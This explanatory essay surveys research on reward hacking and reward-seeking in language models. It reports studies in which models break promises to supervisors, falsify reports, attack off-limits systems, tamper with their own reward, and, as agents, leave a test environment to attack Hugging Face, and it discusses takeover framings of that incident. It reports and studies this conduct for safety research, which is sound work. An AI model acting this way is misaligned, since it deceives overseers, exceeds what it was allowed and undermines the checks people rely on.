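Developers can evidently do a lot to reduce cheating, since its frequency varies widely between current models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports results from the startup Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a reward-hacking rate of 0.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 had 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures cover only the kinds of cheating that Gray Swan tested, and a model may cheat less when it recognizes that it is being tested for cheating.

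Cheating also makes ability harder to measure. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, cheats on 20 and fails the other 30. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the evaluator drops those tasks. No choice is clearly right, because the model might have solved some of the 20 honestly if it had tried. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR reported three estimates that depended on how it scored the cheating, and did not consider them robust.

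### Beliefs about the grader

Reward-seeking is harder to detect than cheating because a model that pursues reward acts the same as one that pursues the developer's goals whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Similarly, the two possible goals in CoinRun led to the same place during training.

Sometimes a model's written reasoning shows that it is working for the grade rather than the task. In one test, a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy saved near the end of a training run) had to produce a random odd number. The prompt contained some apparently stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4. But a model can act on such beliefs without writing them down. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30 to 32% of attempts and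 acted to suit it in 39 to 42%.

The team, from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, therefore changed the model's beliefs and measured what happened to its behaviour. ("Belief" here just means something that training on documents can change and that affects what the model does.) The method has three steps:

1. Write two sets of articles, papers and textbook pages about invented facts. In one set, graders reward a compact form of Python loop called a list comprehension, while users prefer ordinary for-loops. The other set reverses these preferences.
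2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The difference between the copies is the grader gap:

$$\text{Grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is the feature, such as using comprehensions, and $\neg f$ is its opposite. $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the other party, and the subscripts show what each prefers. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. If the documents only made comprehensions more familiar, both copies would use them more and the gap would stay near zero. A model that followed users' preferences over the grader's would have a negative gap.

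Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler but less reliable. Many of the invented facts are implausible, so a capable model might not believe them or might treat the conflict as a test. GPT-5.5 did this in one example and submitted the code the user would prefer.

### What changed during the o3 run

The team applied the method to several checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In the most striking test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its programming task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

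| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so 87% was close to its normal rate. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task done. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. The researchers suspect this happened because all the documents discuss honesty, which makes it more prominent. The gap between the two sets is therefore more informative than either rate alone. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one later.

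The team found a milder version of the trend in ordinary programming style. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly favoured the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties, the model's preference between them changed little, which makes it unlikely that training simply made the model more obedient to everyone.

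The method also passed two checks on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. That version's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The team also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the party it had been trained to please.

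This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affected what the late checkpoint did, because the two copies differed only in the documents they had read. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the increase, because it comes from a single training run, with no comparison run that used better graders. It also doesn't show how the released o3 behaved, because OpenAI trained the model further before release, which may have removed the tendency or only hidden it. A contributor to the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* judges that the tendency was "definitely not completely undone".

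Anthropic has found signs of something similar. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training attempts it sampled. As Højmark and colleagues note, awareness is not the same as reward-seeking. A model could reason about the grader and then ignore its preferences.

If a model becomes reward-seeking, more training may not fix this. Moving the coin helped in CoinRun because the agent then lost reward when it ran to the wrong place. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward loses no reward. Punishing it for dishonesty may only teach it that this grader rewards honesty.

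### The failed replication on Olmo 3

In December 2026, vigji, a participant in the AI safety course ARENA 9.0, published *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, which reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3. The model's developers have released checkpoints from before and after RLVR, so outsiders can study what that stage changed. The effect did not replicate.

Differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement. The o3 run was a leading company's attempt to improve reasoning as much as it could, presumably with much more RL on a wider range of tasks. Olmo 3 had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO before its RLVR stage, and these stages affect how a model reacts to being graded. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the model wrote that it might be in a test. The rate was about 1% during pretraining,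 rose substantially with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with DPO and rose again with RLVR. About three extra weeks of RLVR roughly doubled the rate in the 32-billion-parameter version. So RL seems to have made Olmo more likely to mention tests without making it favour graders, which again suggests that awareness and reward-seeking are separate.

The variety of training tasks may matter too. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to compare reasoning about reward with habits that earn reward without that reasoning. A habit that works on one kind of task gets reinforced only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on every kind. In this model, reward-seeking can outcompete those habits even if it starts out very rare, if training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires diversity to grow by about the same factor. If real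 training works this way, a short, narrow RLVR stage could leave a model unaffected while a longer, broader one changed it.

This explanation is untested, and a null result in a weaker model can also mean that the documents failed to change the model's beliefs. The replication's main advantage is that its code, documents and outputs are public, while nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the o3 experiment. The two results suggest that RLVR doesn't always produce reward-seeking, but they don't show whether o3 or Olmo is more typical of other models.

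### How far bad behaviour spreads

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave worse in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley, Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved model to write insecure code. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model then behaved badly in ways unrelated to code. It suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, gave advice on making money through theft and violence, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

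The same effect can follow reward hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat in realistic programming environments also behaved worse on prompts unlike its training. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute partly reproduced this outside a company's training pipeline, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. One of their most misaligned models was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo. An Olmo model can therefore become misaligned after RL if the training contains enough cheating, even though ordinary RLVR did not make Olmo 3 favour its grader.

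Anthropic's larger experiment of August 2026 gave a different result. Qi and colleagues took a model the size of Claude Opus and trained it with RL in 80 environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew could be cheated. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, would do a great deal of harm to get a good grade. In simulated security tests it attacked systems its instructions had put off limits, and it would also tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model made no unauthorized attacks.

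Without a visible grader, however, Hacker-Opus behaved about as well as the normal model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and refused to escape onto the internet when a user urged it to. Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that its answer would be graded and showing it the grader. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task.

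| Training | Where bad behaviour appeared |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code (2025) | In ordinary conversation, on unrelated subjects |
| Cheating in programming environments (Anthropic, November 2025) | On prompts unlike the training |
| Cheating in 80 real environments (Hacker-Opus, August 2026) | Mainly where a grader was visible |

A narrower effect is better than a general one, but harder to find. Hacker-Opus would have passed ordinary safety tests. People also increasingly use agents for work with visible tests and scores, so an effect that appears only where there is a grader may still cover a large part of their use.

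Tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about oversight respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. This was surprising because one might expect a model to behave better when it notices a test, but it makes more sense if the model treats a test as a task to win. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing them.

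### Why the effect may stay with graded tasks

One explanation is that whether bad behaviour spreads depends on what it implies about the model. In the insecure-code experiments, the effect largely disappeared if the user asked for insecure code for a cybersecurity class. Astral Codex Ten suggests that cheating on a training task may seem similarly excusable, so the model can do it without becoming a villain. Developers can apply this idea through inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model during training that the cheating is allowed. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that this partly prevents the spread but can still have undesirable effects.

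The writer Nostalgebraist proposes a different distinction, between reflexes and goal-seeking. A chatbot's habit of teasing readers with "it's the third reason that matters" is a reflex. The model writes it without planning, and it turns up everywhere, even after the user has asked it to stop. Breaking into a computer to improve a score is goal-seeking, because it takes many steps and the model considers what each one will achieve. On this theory, reflexes carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use, but goal-seeking does not, because breaking into a computer seldom helps with an ordinary request.

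John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes programs that check answers, which can have loopholes to exploit, from graders that apply a looser rubric, which are easier to flatter than to hack. If models treat people more like the second kind, they should misbehave towards people in subtler ways, which would fit sycophancy.

A simpler explanation may be that every RL task has a grader, while the examples of insecure code have none. Training on insecure code therefore doesn't teach the model to limit the behaviour to graded tasks. In RL, a model can learn to limit its cheating to tasks where it notices the grader, much as an image classifier can learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them. The earlier Anthropic result fits this explanation less well, because that model also learned to cheat through RL and its misbehaviour still spread. The experiments differed in their models,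 methods and tests, so choosing between these explanations would require an experiment that varied only whether a grader was visible.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

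One would expect that motive from models that work for the grade. Anthropic found some experimental support for this when it put Hacker-Opus in a simulation of the incident and the model also attacked. The same model had made no unauthorized attacks before it learned to cheat. Anthropic's researchers tentatively concluded that reward hacking in training was a plausible risk factor for such incidents.

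Hacker-Opus shows that training on flawed tasks can produce this behaviour, but not that it did so at OpenAI, because Hacker-Opus is another company's model and its developers deliberately chose some of their worst environments. OpenAI has not published its training data, so outsiders can't tell how many flawed tasks its models were trained on. The test setup must also have contributed, since the agents could reach outside systems and communicate with each other. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without the flawed tasks and give it the same test.

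Christiano argues that the incident unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, and that the main things missing were the ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles. Nostalgebraist's theory, that the attack was a response to one unusual test, is more reassuring. Both accept that the agents pursued a good result in the test, but they disagree about how often a capable model will meet situations where the same kind of plan would help.

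### Training good traits

Good behaviour may also spread, as bad behaviour can. In June 2026, OpenAI described an experiment that added a small amount of data on beneficial traits to its usual RL training. The data consisted of realistic conversations about subjects such as health, law and engineering. Each tested a trait, such as honesty, fairness or openness to correction, in a situation where it was hard to show.

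According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model trained on beneficial traits did better than a comparison model given the same amount of computation. It scored higher on 44 of 53 benchmarks, covering areas such as deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on reward hacking and deception, and training without any health or science conversations improved results on health. Harmful prompts and later harmful fine-tuning had less effect on the model trained on beneficial traits, but it followed helpful instructions as well as before.

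If the training had no effect, we would expect improvement on about half the benchmarks by chance, so improvement on 44 is a clear result, although many of the benchmarks measure related things. The count doesn't show how large the improvements were.

A harder problem is that reward-seeking could produce some of the same scores. A model that had learned that graders like honesty would do well on honesty tests in any subject. The resistance to harmful fine-tuning is some evidence of a deeper change, but a better test would be to give the model documents in which graders reward dishonesty, as in the o3 experiment. If it stayed honest, the training would have changed more than its beliefs about what graders reward.

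### Measuring what makes a trait spread

Most of these explanations propose that training favours certain behaviours. In Redwood Research's behavioral selection model, which describes their shared logic, a pattern of reasoning becomes more common to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training selects. Its final frequency also depends on how likely it was at the start. To test these explanations, researchers need to measure that selection.

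Evolutionary biology has a formula for this, the Price equation. Suppose one update multiplies the probability of each attempt $a$ by a factor $w(a)$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one:

$$\pi'(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\,w(a)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

Let $s(a)$ be 1 if an attempt has a certain trait and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's frequency $T$ is the average of $s$, and it changes by

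$$\Delta T = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w s]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[s] = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, s)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

For example, suppose 20% of attempts flatter the user. Attempts with flattery pass 60% of the time and the others 40%, and each update makes a passing attempt 10% more likely before rescaling. The average factor is then 1.06 with flattery, 1.04 without it, and 1.044 overall. The covariance between flattery and the factor is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.02 = 0.0032$. Dividing this by 1.044 shows that flattery rises by about 0.3 percentage points in one update.

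Reward can make flattery more common even if flattery doesn't cause the success, as long as it is common in the attempts that use a better method. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this on small language models with artificial traits correlated with answer quality. Traits with a positive correlation spread, those with a negative correlation declined, and the Price equation tracked the changes very closely. A trait that no attempt showed could not spread, however strong its correlation with reward.

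How often a model cheats before RL can depend on what it has read. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary Anthropic report by Hu, Wright and colleagues, describes models trained on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat but contained no demonstrations of it. The models then cheated more or less, depending on the documents. Later RL would therefore have more or less cheating to reinforce.

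In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the training pressures behind a change in a trait. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Developers can't tell what to fix just from knowing that cheating became more common, but they might if they knew which pressure caused the increase.

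The invented training set from earlier shows why this is useful. Selective cheating has a pass rate 4.8 percentage points higher than honest work. Weak tests contribute 3.2 of those points (8% of tasks times a 40-point advantage), and impossible tasks contribute 1.6 (2% of tasks times an 80-point advantage). A developer going by average reward would repair the weak tests first. But GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes. If one attempt in 16 cheats, the impossible tasks push the model toward cheating about as strongly as the tasks with weak tests do, although there are only a quarter as many.
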